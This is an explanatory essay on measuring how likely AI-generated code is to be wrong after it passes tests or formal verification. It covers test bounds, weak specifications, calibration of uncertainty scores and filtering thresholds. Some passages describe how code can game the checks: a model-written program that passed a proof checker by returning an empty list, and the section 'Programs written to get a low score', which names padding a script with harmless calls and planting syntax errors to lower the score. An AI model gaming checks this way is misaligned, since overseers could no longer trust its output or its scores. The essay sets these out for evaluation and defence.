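A program that fails more often than the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests. When *n* is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Ten passing tests, a reasonable number for a small function, can't rule out failure on a quarter of inputs.

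Under the standards for safety-critical software, a strong claim needs many tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To be 99% confident that the software fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies, the operator needed 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure.

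Even that doesn't mean the software will probably survive a long period of use. Littlewood and Wright start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. After *n* passes, the chance that the next *m* uses all succeed is then

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 100 passes, the chance of getting through the next 101 uses without a failure is only 50%.

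A uniform prior overestimates the failure rate of code from a model that usually writes good code. Ron and colleagues' missile-interceptor programs had each passed 200 acceptance tests, which would give a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, but their average failure rate on a million random inputs was 0.04%. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that can include prior knowledge about failure rates. For AI-written code, a reasonable prior would be based on the failure rates of earlier programs by the same model on similar tasks.

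Miller and colleagues' formulas can also adjust the estimate when the expected inputs change. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of failure on the next input after *n* passes is 1/(*n* + 2). Suppose a program has passed 90 tests with ordinary inputs and 10 with unusual ones, such as empty files. If 10% of real inputs are unusual, the overall estimate is 0.9/92 + 0.1/12, or 1.8%. If half are unusual, the estimate for the same program and tests rises to 4.7%.

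Testers who don't know what inputs a program will get in real use can still estimate how much a random search has left to find. Marcel Böhme, who studies automated software testing, has adapted a method from ecology to do this. If biologists catch 1,000 animals and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 1.2%. The same method works for a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, with kinds of behaviour in place of species. If 12 of 1,000 inputs each produced a kind of behaviour that no other input did, the chance that the next input produces a new kind is also about 1.2%.

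Residual risk is Böhme's term for the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered bug. If every undiscovered bug would show up as a new kind of behaviour, this risk can't be higher than the chance that the next input shows a new kind of behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for crashes. It fails for the museum function if "behaviour" means which lines ran, because an age of 65 runs the same lines as an age of 30. The estimate also applies only to the kind of inputs the fuzzer generates, which may look nothing like those in real use.

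### When the bound doesn't apply

Few test suites for AI-written code are random samples of real use, because developers and models choose the tests, often writing several variations on one case. Under Ma and colleagues' correction for similar tests, 100 tests with an average correlation of 0.05 count as about 17 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 16%, compared with 3% for 100 independent tests. If the tests leave out a whole class of inputs, they give no valid bound for that class, however many the program passes.

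Handpicked tests can also be better than random ones. A test at age 65 exposes the museum bug, but randomly sampling visitors might take a while to reach someone that age. The formula doesn't account for this, so it can understate the evidence a well-designed suite provides.

Repairing and retesting a program gives it more chances to pass by luck. A program that fails on 10% of inputs has a 35% chance of passing ten random tests. If it gets ten new tests after every failure, and the repairs don't lower its failure rate, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of the first five sets. Someone who sees only the final pass would calculate a bound of 26% on the failure rate, which ignores the earlier failures.

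Littlewood and Wright therefore make the required number of passes depend on the failures so far. With no failures, their version of the reactor test needs 4,602 passes (one fewer than before, because of the uniform prior). If the software fails on the 1,000th test, it needs another 5,635 passes after the repair. If it fails on the first test, it needs 6,634. If it fails on the last test, it needs only 2,033, because the earlier passes still count as evidence. These numbers assume that a repair adds no serious new fault, which would be a bold assumption for code that a language model has rewritten.

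Most repair loops reuse the same tests every round, which is worse than drawing new ones. The model is told which tests fail and changes the program until they pass. The tests are then no longer a sample independent of the program, so the formula doesn't apply to them. This can be fixed by drawing new tests after the last edit and counting only those. If the program fails one of them and goes back for repair, those tests can no longer be counted either.

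### Proofs of very little

A proof covers every permitted input, so sample size is not a problem, but the proof may establish almost nothing about the program. A proof is vacuous if the statement it proves holds for a trivial reason unrelated to the program's purpose. This happens when a postcondition is always true, or when a precondition, which limits the permitted inputs, rules out every input.

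*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives an example of a model-written program that passed the proof checker without doing its task, which was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be sorted. It also required that a number be in the result exactly when it was in the original list *and* appeared once in the result. The program returned an empty list every time. An empty list counts as sorted, and it meets the second requirement because no number is in it or appears in it once, so both sides of the condition are false for every number.

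A specification can also be partly right. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model-written specification for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The checker OpenJML reported no errors, but the specification requires only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, and it allows any result for every other character. A method that always returned "A" would satisfy it. The precondition, in contrast, is too strict and excludes valid inputs such as "+".

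A proof may also rest on steps that the verifier assumed. In Dafny, a programmer can mark a statement as an axiom or switch off verification for part of the code. The prompt in the earlier system that Vempaty and colleagues reproduced showed the model how to list example inputs with their expected outputs. Dafny assumes these examples are correct during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. Assumed steps resemble the unchecked calls in an OpenROAD script. Software can find many assumed steps by searching for a few keywords, but weak specifications are much harder to find because nothing in the text marks them as weak.

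### How often specifications are too weak

Vempaty and colleagues' results suggest that weak specifications are common even when the program is right. Their system, VCG, produced 1,316 LeetCode solutions that passed both Dafny's verification and the hidden tests. They then used software to turn each postcondition into a runnable check, test whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones, and compare the precondition with the intended one. Only 535 of the specifications (41%) passed. Most of the other programs were probably correct, but their proofs didn't establish that.

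Smaller models do worse on a simpler task. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), models added assertions to correct programs, stating what should be true at certain points. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.89 for assertions that could run, 0.63 for assertions that held in the correct program, and 0.26 for completeness, which also requires the assertions to reject faulty versions. A typical weak assertion was that a list's length is at least zero.

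Common faults are easy to recognise once pointed out. *VERINA* (2025) shows a generated precondition that is just "True", although the task stated several constraints. In another example, o4-mini's postcondition for a string of digits did not rule out leading zeros, a detail that whoever wrote the tests might also forget.

Ordinary examples can expose many of these faults. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak in one attempt, too strong in another and correct in a third, and Dafny verified the program each time. The researchers also gave Dafny negative tests, which it should reject if the specification is good, and had the model try again if Dafny accepted them. Across 110 programs, the tests reliably exposed incorrect and incomplete specifications. However, the tasks had known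 solutions, and the method needs someone to supply correct and incorrect outputs.

Specifications have the same weakness as tests when a model writes them from faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect C programs and asked for formal specifications. The models wrote a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. In a smaller number of cases, the faulty program passed verification against its own specification. More than half of those specifications were *misled*, meaning the model had followed the faulty code, and the rest were too weak. For GPT-5.5, 82% were misled. Adding clauses to a misled specification wouldn't help, because its existing clauses describe the wrong behaviour in detail.

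### Clover's consistency checks

To expose weak specifications, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compares three descriptions of the same program: the code, the formal annotations (preconditions and postconditions) and an English description. The idea is that an error in one should make it disagree with the others.

Clover runs six checks. Dafny first tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. The other five use a language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, to reconstruct one description from another:

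| Starting from | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares the result with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Code | Runs both on five inputs |
| English description | Code | Runs both on five inputs |
| English description | Annotations | Asks Dafny to prove them equivalent |
| Annotations | English description | Asks GPT-4 whether the meaning is the same |
| Code | English description | Asks GPT-4 whether the meaning is the same |

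The program must pass all six checks. The earlier specification for finding the largest number in a list, which requires only that the result be zero or more, could fail two of them. GPT-4 might write a program that returns 0 when it sees the annotations without the code, and that program would give different outputs from the original. When it starts from the English description, it will probably write annotations that mention the largest number, and Dafny can't prove those equivalent to "zero or more".

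Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs in Dafny and made four incorrect versions of each. They designed all 240 to pass Dafny's own check, for instance by weakening the annotations. Clover rejected all of them. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 if each check could succeed on any of ten attempts. It wrongly rejected most of the others because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

The individual checks were much less reliable than all of them combined. When only the annotations were too weak, rebuilding the code from them exposed the problem in 26 of 60 cases, and in only 16 when GPT-4 had ten attempts. GPT-4 can guess what a program should do from incomplete annotations, so the rebuilt code often works. Rebuilding the annotations from the English description exposed the problem in all 60 cases. When the annotations and the English description were both weakened in the same way,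 that check caught only 30 with ten attempts, and Clover relied on other checks to catch the rest. GPT-4 often missed omissions when it compared English descriptions.

Clover also found faults that its designers hadn't planted. In a published set of 50 Dafny programs, 33 were suitable for the method, and Clover rejected nine of them. Six of the nine were faulty, including one with a postcondition that was too weak. The 24 programs it accepted were all correct.

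Clover accepted no incorrect version of the 60 programs, but 60 is a small sample. If the programs were drawn at random from a larger collection, the 95% upper bound on the share of that collection for which Clover accepts an incorrect version would be about 5%. But the programs were short, each had a single method, and the researchers invented the errors. A model's own errors could be harder to catch, because GPT-4 may repeat the same misunderstanding in the code, the annotations and the reconstructions. Clover also needs a description that specifies exactly one output for every input, which few real requests do.

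Clover gives a single verdict, but its six results could also be used as an uncertainty score. A program that fails only because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny should get a lower uncertainty score than one whose annotations and description clearly disagree.

### Fully checked and still wrong

The OpenROAD checked share doesn't account for the values passed to methods, so it can't be used to detect a script that resizes the wrong cell. It also doesn't account for conditions and loops, so a script that changes only the first of the ten cells it should change can have a checked share of 100%.

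Programs with a larger checked share may even have more errors. When Vempaty and colleagues reproduced the earlier Dafny system, programs with a postcondition passed their tests less often than programs without one. The difference was 14 percentage points on HumanEval, 6.5 on LeetCode problems and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench. The model may have written postconditions more often for harder problems, where it also made more mistakes. The postconditions themselves probably don't make programs worse. But a score that treated a postcondition as a sign of safety would have rated the group that failed more often as safer on all three sets. Any test of a checked-share score should therefore compare programs for tasks of similar difficulty.

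The share is also easy to raise without making the program safer. If the ten-call script gains ten harmless calls to known methods, its uncertainty falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but the three unchecked calls are still there. Similarly, a test that runs code without checking the result raises line coverage. A repair loop that rewards a higher share could push a model to add such calls and tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers to use coverage to find the parts of a program that need more tests, and warned against setting a fixed percentage as a target. The same advice suits OpenROAD scripts, because an engineer given a list of three unchecked calls can look them up in the documentation, but can do little with a score of 0.3 alone.

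## Combining the signals into one meaningful number

A list of unchecked calls shows an engineer where to look, but deciding which of many scripts to run is easier with one number for each. Jayasuriya and colleagues get that number by adding up their three scores:

*u* = *α*₁ × code-level score + *α*₂ × history score + *α*₃ × unchecked share

The three weights add up to 1, but the paper doesn't give their values or explain how to choose them. If they are equal, a ten-call script with a code-level score of 0.1, a history score of 0.27 and an unchecked share of 0.3 has a total of 0.22.

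A total of 0.22 doesn't mean the script has a 22% chance of failing, because the total averages a share of methods, a mixture of repair measures and a share of calls. Scripts that score 0.22 might fail 5% of the time or 60%. The gap between a score and the actual probability can be very large. In *Functional Entropy*, several scores based on token probabilities had an expected calibration error above 0.70 on SQL.

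Averaging is also a poor way to combine evidence, because an average can't be higher than its largest part. In the earlier example, each of three independent warnings alone raised the chance of error to 27%, and all three together raised it to 59%, but the average of three 27% estimates is still 27%. Averaging can also hide a single decisive sign. An invalid import could give a script a code-level score of 1, but if the other two scores are 0, the combined score is only 0.33.

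### Fitting a curve to past outcomes

To get a probability from the score, someone has to collect scripts that passed the verifier, find out which of them were wrong, and fit a curve to the results. Platt scaling is logistic regression with the score as its only input:

P(wrong | pass, *u*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bu*))

The fit finds the *a* and *b* that make the observed outcomes most probable. With *a* = −3 and *b* = 6, a score of 0.22 means a 16% chance that the script is wrong, and a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance.

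Isotonic regression assumes only that the failure rate never falls as the score rises. Where the data break this rule, it merges neighbouring scores and gives them their joint failure rate. The table shows the idea for 200 passed scripts in five bands, although the real method works on individual scores:

| Score band (40 scripts each) | Failures | Observed rate | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
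| Lowest | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Second | 3 | 7.5% | 6.25% |
| Third | 2 | 5% | 6.25% |
| Fourth | 6 | 15% | 15% |
| Highest | 8 | 20% | 20% |

Isotonic regression can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it is more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* rejects it because most software engineering benchmarks are too small to prevent this overfitting.

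Either curve can look well calibrated on the scripts used to fit it, so it should be tested on held-out scripts. These should come from tasks not used in the fit, since two scripts for the same task are likely to share a fault.

A fitted curve that always rises corrects the scores without changing their ranking. The script with the higher score still has the higher estimate, so a filter that keeps the safest 80% keeps the same scripts. *Beyond Confidence*, which tested seven models that classify code as defective or not, shows how little calibration can achieve on its own. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error of one score from as much as 72% to below 1%, but rejecting the most uncertain predictions by that score still gave an average accuracy of only 0.77 to 0.84. Rejecting at random would have done about as well, since the models were right on 76% to 85% of all cases. Rejecting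 by better scores gave an average accuracy of about 0.92.

### Counting an unknown method twice

Two of the three signals in the OpenROAD ranking overlap, although Jayasuriya and colleagues call them complementary, and no curve can correct this. If a script calls an unknown method on an object whose type the verifier has identified, the method is missing from the list of valid names, which raises the code-level score. It is also missing from the list for that type, so the call counts as unchecked.

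In the ten-call script, the one unknown method adds 0.1 to each of these scores. After weighting, it contributes 0.067 of the 0.22 total, or 30%. A call on an object of unknown type contributes half as much because it raises only the unchecked share. The history score may also overlap with the others, because the verifier's third layer checks for unsupported methods and can send a script back for repair if it finds one.

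For ranking, double counting only gives unknown methods more weight, which may even improve the ranking. It does more damage when someone treats the signals as independent and multiplies odds. If a warning about an unknown method raises the chance of error from 15% to 27%, counting it twice would raise the chance to 42%.

Limiting the unchecked share to calls on objects of unknown type removes the overlap. The script would then have a code-level score of 0.1 and an unchecked share of 0.2, and each doubtful call would count once.

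### Letting the data set the weights

Logistic regression can also take the three scores as separate inputs and choose a weight for each:

ln(odds of being wrong) = *a* + *b*₁ × code-level score + *b*₂ × history score + *b*₃ × unchecked share

Fitting the signals' weights together can change the ranking, unlike fitting a curve to their total. It also avoids double counting, because if two signals always rise and fall together, the fit can only determine their combined effect. Their separate weights then mean little, and a small weight doesn't show that a signal is useless. A signal can also get a negative weight. The OpenROAD convergence term might get one if it were a separate input, because scripts that pass at once get its worst value.

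In program repair, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) similarly predicted which patches were correct by combining hand-designed features with features learned by a model.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) applied logistic regression to records of AI agents answering questions. They summarised the token probabilities in each run with 48 features, such as how confidence changed between steps and how uncertain the agent was at the end. Because so many features overlapped, they needed to limit the size of the weights. One version used ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights and spreads them across similar features, and the other used the lasso, which sets many weights to zero.

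The lasso version usually did better. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.649 for the best simpler score. It also worked with little data. Zhang and colleagues found that on a set of factual questions with 100 to 400 labelled runs, logistic regression had lower average error than neural networks and varied much less between samples.

The most useful features depended on the task. For GPQA, they were mostly about the first and last steps, while for the factual questions they were spread across the whole run. The best weights for OpenROAD scripts may therefore work poorly for bug fixes.

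### The three-signal ensemble

*Code Is More Than Text* combines signals that overlap much less:

- The lexical signal is the average entropy of the five most uncertain tokens.
- For the algorithmic signal, the model writes ten plans for the task in plain English. The less their steps resemble one another in wording, the higher the uncertainty.
- For the functional signal, the model writes ten tests, and the uncertainty is the share of them that the program fails.

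The weights, found by a search on separate validation data, are 0.2 for the lexical signal and 0.4 for each of the others. Across five models and four sets of Python problems, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.776. The best method borrowed from research on ordinary text, chosen separately for each model, averaged 0.696.

Most of that improvement comes from the tests. Averaging the published results for the functional signal alone gives 0.752, so the other two signals add only about 0.02. In an experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing the tests lowered AUROC by 13.1 points, while removing the plans lowered it by 0.9 and removing token entropy by 0.2. The tests would probably reveal fewer additional errors in code that has already passed a test-based verifier.

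In the same experiment, the correlations between the signals were between 0.10 and 0.22. Low correlation means the signals don't repeat one another, but it doesn't make them useful, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with all three. Token entropy was only weakly correlated with the tests, yet removing it made almost no difference.

Combining signals with fixed weights can also give a worse score than using one signal alone. On the introductory APPS problems, the plans alone had an AUROC of 0.803 for Devstral-Small, but the full combination had 0.752.

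The three signals have different scales, so the ensemble replaces each value with its rank among the programs in the evaluation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This stops one signal from dominating because its numbers are larger, but the resulting score is not a calibrated probability. Even if 90% of the programs in a batch are wrong, half of the batch still ranks below 0.5, and a program's score can change when the rest of the batch changes. For this reason, *Code Is More Than Text* does not report calibration error. One remedy is to rank each new program against a fixed collection of past programs, then fit a calibration curve to the combined score.

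### Few failures to learn from

Fitting a score to the programs a verifier passes is harder when the verifier is better, because fewer of those programs are failures. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 200 passed programs include about 20 failures. At 2%, it would take about 1,000 passed programs to find 20 failures, and someone would have to determine whether each program was correct.

Twenty failures are too few to measure even one warning sign precisely. If the sign appears on 6 of the 20 wrong programs and 18 of the 180 correct ones, the odds of being wrong are 3.9 times as high with the sign as without it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 11, so the sign could be almost worthless or very informative. Holding out a quarter of the programs would leave about 15 failures for the fit and five for the check. Cross-validation makes better use of the 20 failures by repeating the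 fit with a different part held out each time.

More elaborate methods need more failures. *Fine-grained Approaches* fitted a separate curve to each cluster of similar code changes, which improved calibration, especially for changes made in response to review comments. It had 1,615 to 1,917 labelled examples for each kind of task. Splitting 20 failures among five clusters would leave four in each. *Predicting Patch Correctness Based on the Similarity of Failing Test Cases* (2021) describes the same difficulty in program repair, where learned filters need many labelled examples of both correct and overfitted patches.

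Carefully choosing which passed programs to review is better than substituting rejected ones, which are easier to find but contain the faults that the verifier already catches. Suppose a rough score picks out the riskiest tenth of 2,000 passed programs, and 40% of that tenth are wrong, compared with 6.7% of the rest. Reviewing 200 programs at random would find about 20 failures, while reviewing 100 from each group would find about 47. Each reviewed program from the larger group must then count nine times as much in the fit as one from the riskiest tenth, or the fit will overestimate how often programs fail.

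The labels can also be wrong. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) found ten overfitted patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Its generated tests caught 72% of the overfitted patches. If 20 of 200 patches were failures, a method that caught the same share would find about 14. The other six would be labelled correct, and the score would be fitted to a failure rate of 7% instead of 10%.

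Running an OpenROAD script is an easy way to label it, but the label only covers crashes and timeouts. A score fitted to these labels would estimate the chance that a script crashes or times out, which may be much lower than the chance that it is wrong.

### New models, libraries and verifiers

A fitted score reflects the conditions that produced its data. Developers often want to use such a score on the output of a new tool. *PatchZero* (2023) gives the example of a programmer who wants to filter patches from a new repair system. There may be no labelled patches from that system yet.

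Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested how well a predictor works on a model it was not fitted to. Using records of ten models attempting the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Cao fitted the predictor to nine models and applied it to the tenth, leaving out each model in turn. The predictor estimated during each run whether the agent would succeed, and made a decision once its confidence reached 95%.

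Over all ten models, the average confidence in predictions of success was only 0.019 higher than the actual success rate. But for gpt-5-mini, the predictor was about 97% confident on average, and only 78.3% of the 235 runs succeeded. Most models differed less than this, and when Cao used one predictor for two unfamiliar models at a time, their errors typically differed by about 0.02. Still, a predictor with a small average error over past models can be badly wrong on the next one.

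If a new model simply fails more often, the estimates are easy to adjust. If the failure rate among passed scripts rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of failure rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Multiplying the odds for the script with a 16% estimate by 2.25 gives a new estimate of 30%. This is valid only if the distribution of scores is unchanged among correct scripts and among wrong ones. For gpt-5-mini, a correction of this kind reduced the gap only from 0.186 to 0.142, even though Cao used the model's true success rate, so most of the error had some other cause.

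When a score is applied to a different set of questions, its ranking may hold up even if its probabilities become much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues fitted a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder. AUROC was 0.645, almost identical to the 0.644 of a score fitted on the exam itself, but expected calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Fitting a new calibration curve to a few labelled cases might correct the probabilities, but it wouldn't help when the ranking also gets worse. The ranking did get worse when they applied a score fitted on simple factual questions to GPQA, where AUROC was 0.629 instead of 0.706.

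A score that ranks failures as more uncertain than successes for one model might do the reverse for another. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond "What to Retrieve"*, studied code generation in which the model receives relevant code and documentation from a project. Their uncertainty score combined token entropy with two measures of disagreement between samples, using the same weights for every model. In a diagnostic test, its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.905 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.167 for GPT-4o-mini, whose failures tended to get lower uncertainty scores than its successes. They concluded that the score's reliability depended strongly on the model.

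The diagnostic test had only ten tasks, so neither figure is precise. With one program per task, there would be at most 25 success-failure pairs to compare, so a single program could change the AUROC considerably. A separate test on held-out tasks used a narrower score, which estimated whether each method retrieved from the project was irrelevant to the task. This score did about equally well for both models, with an AUROC of 0.735 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.791 for Gemini.

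A new library version can weaken a signal even if the model stays the same. When the list of valid names missed 2% of real calls, a flagged call had a one in three chance of being invented. If a new OpenROAD release adds methods and the list now misses 6%, the same 1,000 calls produce about 59 false flags and 10 true ones, and the chance falls to one in seven. If a release removes methods, an old list fails to flag calls to them because it still treats them as valid.

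Improving the verifier also makes the old fit obsolete. If the OpenROAD verifier began to reject every script with an unknown method, the passed scripts would no longer differ on that signal, and the overall failure rate would probably fall. A longer repair limit would change the repair histories, so three rewrites might no longer indicate the same risk of failure as in the old data.

Recording outcomes can reveal such changes. If 100 independent scripts each have an estimated failure chance of 10%, about ten should fail. If the estimates were right, 18 or more would fail only about 1% of the time, so seeing that many failures is a good reason to stop using the score until someone has refitted it.

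### Programs written to get a low score

A fitted score can also stop working when code generation is optimized to lower it, for example if training rewards a model for low uncertainty scores or a repair loop rewrites a script until its score falls below a threshold.

The OpenROAD score would be easy to lower this way. The ten harmless calls that halved the ten-call script's unchecked share would also halve its code-level score, lowering the total from 0.22 to 0.16. A deliberate syntax error in the first draft would also improve the score, because the history formula gives a script that passes at once a worse score than one that passes after a thorough rewrite.

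Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a model can't solve a task, but 5% of its wrong programs pass the verifier with a low uncertainty score. If the system makes 20 independent attempts and keeps the one with the lowest score, the chance of ending up with such a program is 64%, so a risk estimate based on single attempts would be far too low.

It is safest to calculate the score only after the model has finished, and to keep it out of prompts and training rewards. If the system selects programs by score, the fit should use programs selected the same way. Reviewers should also check a random sample of low-scoring programs, since reviewing only high-scoring ones would miss programs altered to look safe.

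## Filtering programs before they are run

With a calibrated score, an engineer can estimate the chance that a program is wrong even though it passed the verifier. To use the score as a filter, the engineer must also decide how high that chance can be before a program is withheld, and what to do with the withheld programs.

### The threshold for running a program

Let *p* be the probability that the program is wrong, *B* the benefit of running a correct program and *C* the cost of running a wrong one. If withholding a program gains and loses nothing, running it gains on average

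(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*

which is positive when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold is 50% if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, 10% if it does nine times as much (*C* = 9*B*), and 1% if it does 99 times as much. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so the engineer doesn't have to assign an absolute value to either.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to classify a case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for grading language models. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, and it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With *t* = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, which is the case *C* = 9*B*.

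An organisation can also raise the threshold by making mistakes less harmful. If releasing a change to a few users first cuts *C* from 9*B* to *B*, a program with a 40% chance of being wrong becomes worth running.

### Error rate and share kept

A stricter filter usually leaves fewer errors among the programs it keeps, but it also withholds more correct programs. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised this in 2010 as the risk–coverage trade-off, where coverage means the share kept. Suppose a score ranks the 157 accepted programs from the earlier example, 24 of which are wrong. Four settings of the filter might give these results:

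| Programs kept | Correct | Wrong | False discovery rate | Net benefit if *C* = 9*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 133 | 24 | 15.3% | −83*B* |
| 125 | 113 | 12 | 9.6% | 5*B* |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 5.6% | 40*B* |
| 60 | 57 | 3 | 5.0% | 30*B* |

Keeping 125 programs brings the false discovery rate below 10%, but this is too many, because the 10% threshold applies to each program and the false discovery rate is an average. Of the 35 riskiest programs among those 125, seven (20%) are wrong, so running those 35 loses more than it gains. Keeping 60 programs instead of 90 is too strict, since only two of the 30 extra programs withheld are wrong. A 10% false discovery rate alone doesn't show whether a filter is too loose or too strict.

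Even a perfect filter has to withhold something. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share that any filter must withhold to cut the error rate from *μ* to *α*:

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

A filter reaches this minimum if every program it withholds is wrong. To reduce the share of wrong programs from 15.3% to 5%, a perfect filter would withhold 17 of the 157 programs, leaving seven wrong ones among 140. A filter using the score in the table has to withhold 97 to reach the same rate.

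Real scores vary widely in how many tasks must be refused to keep the error rate within a set limit. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) compared two scores on MBPP with the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, allowing an error rate of up to 20%. Staying within that limit required refusing 30% of the tasks with the paper's own score and more than 80% with perplexity, which is based on the average token probability.

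At the other extreme, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested a score based partly on how often the same model had succeeded at similar tasks. Withholding the least confident 10% of attempts raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 points on agent tasks. In their main results, the only agent setting with room for such a gain is Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. The model succeeded 80% of the time there, so withholding only failures would have added 8.9 points, and nearly every attempt withheld in that best case was a failure. However, no verifier had removed the easy failures beforehand.

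### What the OpenROAD filter achieved

Jayasuriya and colleagues report five figures for their uncertainty filter:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success on step 1 | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Success on step 2 | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| Overall success | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| "Verifier false positive rate" | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Verifier precision | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The last two rows give the same result, because the "false positive rate" here is the false discovery rate, or one minus precision. The actual false positive rate could be far higher than 6.7%, but calculating it would require knowing how many of the rejected scripts would have failed.

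The paper doesn't report the number of programs in the comparison, the threshold, the weights, the share of programs withheld, or the contribution of each of the three signals. Without the share withheld, readers can't weigh any reduction in errors against the number of programs lost.

The rise in overall success from 72% to 84% is harder to explain than the rise in precision. Withholding a script can prevent a failed run but can't make the task succeed, so a filter that only withholds scripts can at best leave the success rate across all tasks unchanged. Either the pipeline must have rewritten the withheld scripts, or the withheld tasks must have been left out of the count.

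The published percentages suggest that the pipeline rewrites the scripts the filter withholds. In multi-step tasks, the pipeline runs a script only after the verifier accepts it, so every success comes from an accepted script. If precision is also per task, the share of tasks with an accepted script is the success rate divided by precision, which is 72/80 = 90% without the filter and 84/93.3 = 90% with it. Out of 100 tasks, 90 would have an accepted script in both cases, but 18 of those scripts would fail without the filter and 6 with it. If withheld tasks were dropped from the count instead, the share would fall below 90%, because tasks the verifier rejected would make up more of the total.

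If the pipeline did rewrite the withheld scripts, part of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than from the score. Suppose each withheld script gets one rewrite, and 80% of rewrites work. To turn 12 failures into successes, the filter would have had to withhold at least 15 of the 18 failing scripts, even if it withheld no working ones. That would be unusually accurate, since most signals only weakly predict errors in code that has passed a verifier. The pipeline may have rewritten scripts more than once, or something else may have contributed. In a separate experiment on multi-step tasks, a second pass in which the model reviewed the whole sequence of steps raised success from 70% to 84%, the same final rate as with the filter. Rewriting an equal number of randomly chosen scripts would show how much the uncertainty score contributes.

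The number of programs also matters. The precision figures alone would fit as few as 15 accepted scripts. The success rates are all multiples of 2%, and the smallest number of tasks that gives all of them exactly is 50, which would mean 45 accepted scripts. Jayasuriya and colleagues built a set of 100 multi-step prompts, which would mean 90. The following 95% confidence intervals are illustrations for these three sizes, not results from the paper:

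| Accepted scripts | Working scripts, before and after | Interval for precision before | Interval for precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 and 14 | 55% to 93% | 70% to 99% |
| 45 | 36 and 42 | 66% to 89% | 82% to 98% |
| 90 | 72 and 84 | 71% to 87% | 86% to 97% |

All three pairs of intervals overlap, though only slightly with 90 scripts. The overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, because the two versions presumably ran on the same tasks. If the filter turned six failures into successes among 45 scripts and no successes into failures, a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the size of the improvement would still be very uncertain.

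### Selective code generation

A filter tuned on past programs may let through more errors on new ones. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, developed a method that sets the threshold with a statistical guarantee. It returns a program if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise answers "I don't know". The threshold comes from a calibration set of problems with known solutions:

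1. **Score the programs.** The model writes one program per problem. By default, its confidence score is the average log probability of the program's tokens.
2. **Label them.** A fuzzer runs each known solution on many generated inputs and records the outputs as tests. A program counts as correct if it passes enough of these tests to show, with 95% confidence, that it would pass at least a set share of all such tests.
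3. **Try a threshold.** The method counts how many programs score above it and how many of those are wrong.
4. **Allow for luck.** From these two counts, the binomial distribution gives an upper bound on the true false discovery rate. The method adds 5 percentage points for possible labelling mistakes.
5. **Choose the threshold.** A binary search looks for the lowest threshold whose total is within the target, so as to keep as many programs as possible.

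In most experiments with this default score, the target was a false discovery rate of at most 30%, with 90% confidence. The search tries several thresholds, and any of them could pass by luck, so the method divides the 10% chance of error among them. With 1,000 calibration problems, it allows for ten thresholds, so each bound has 99% confidence.

Suppose one threshold keeps 500 of the 1,000 programs, and 115 of those 500 are wrong. The observed error rate is 23%, the upper bound is about 28%, and adding 5 points gives 33%, which is above the target. A stricter threshold keeps 400 programs, and 76 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is then 19%, the upper bound is 24%, and adding 5 points gives 29%, which meets the target.

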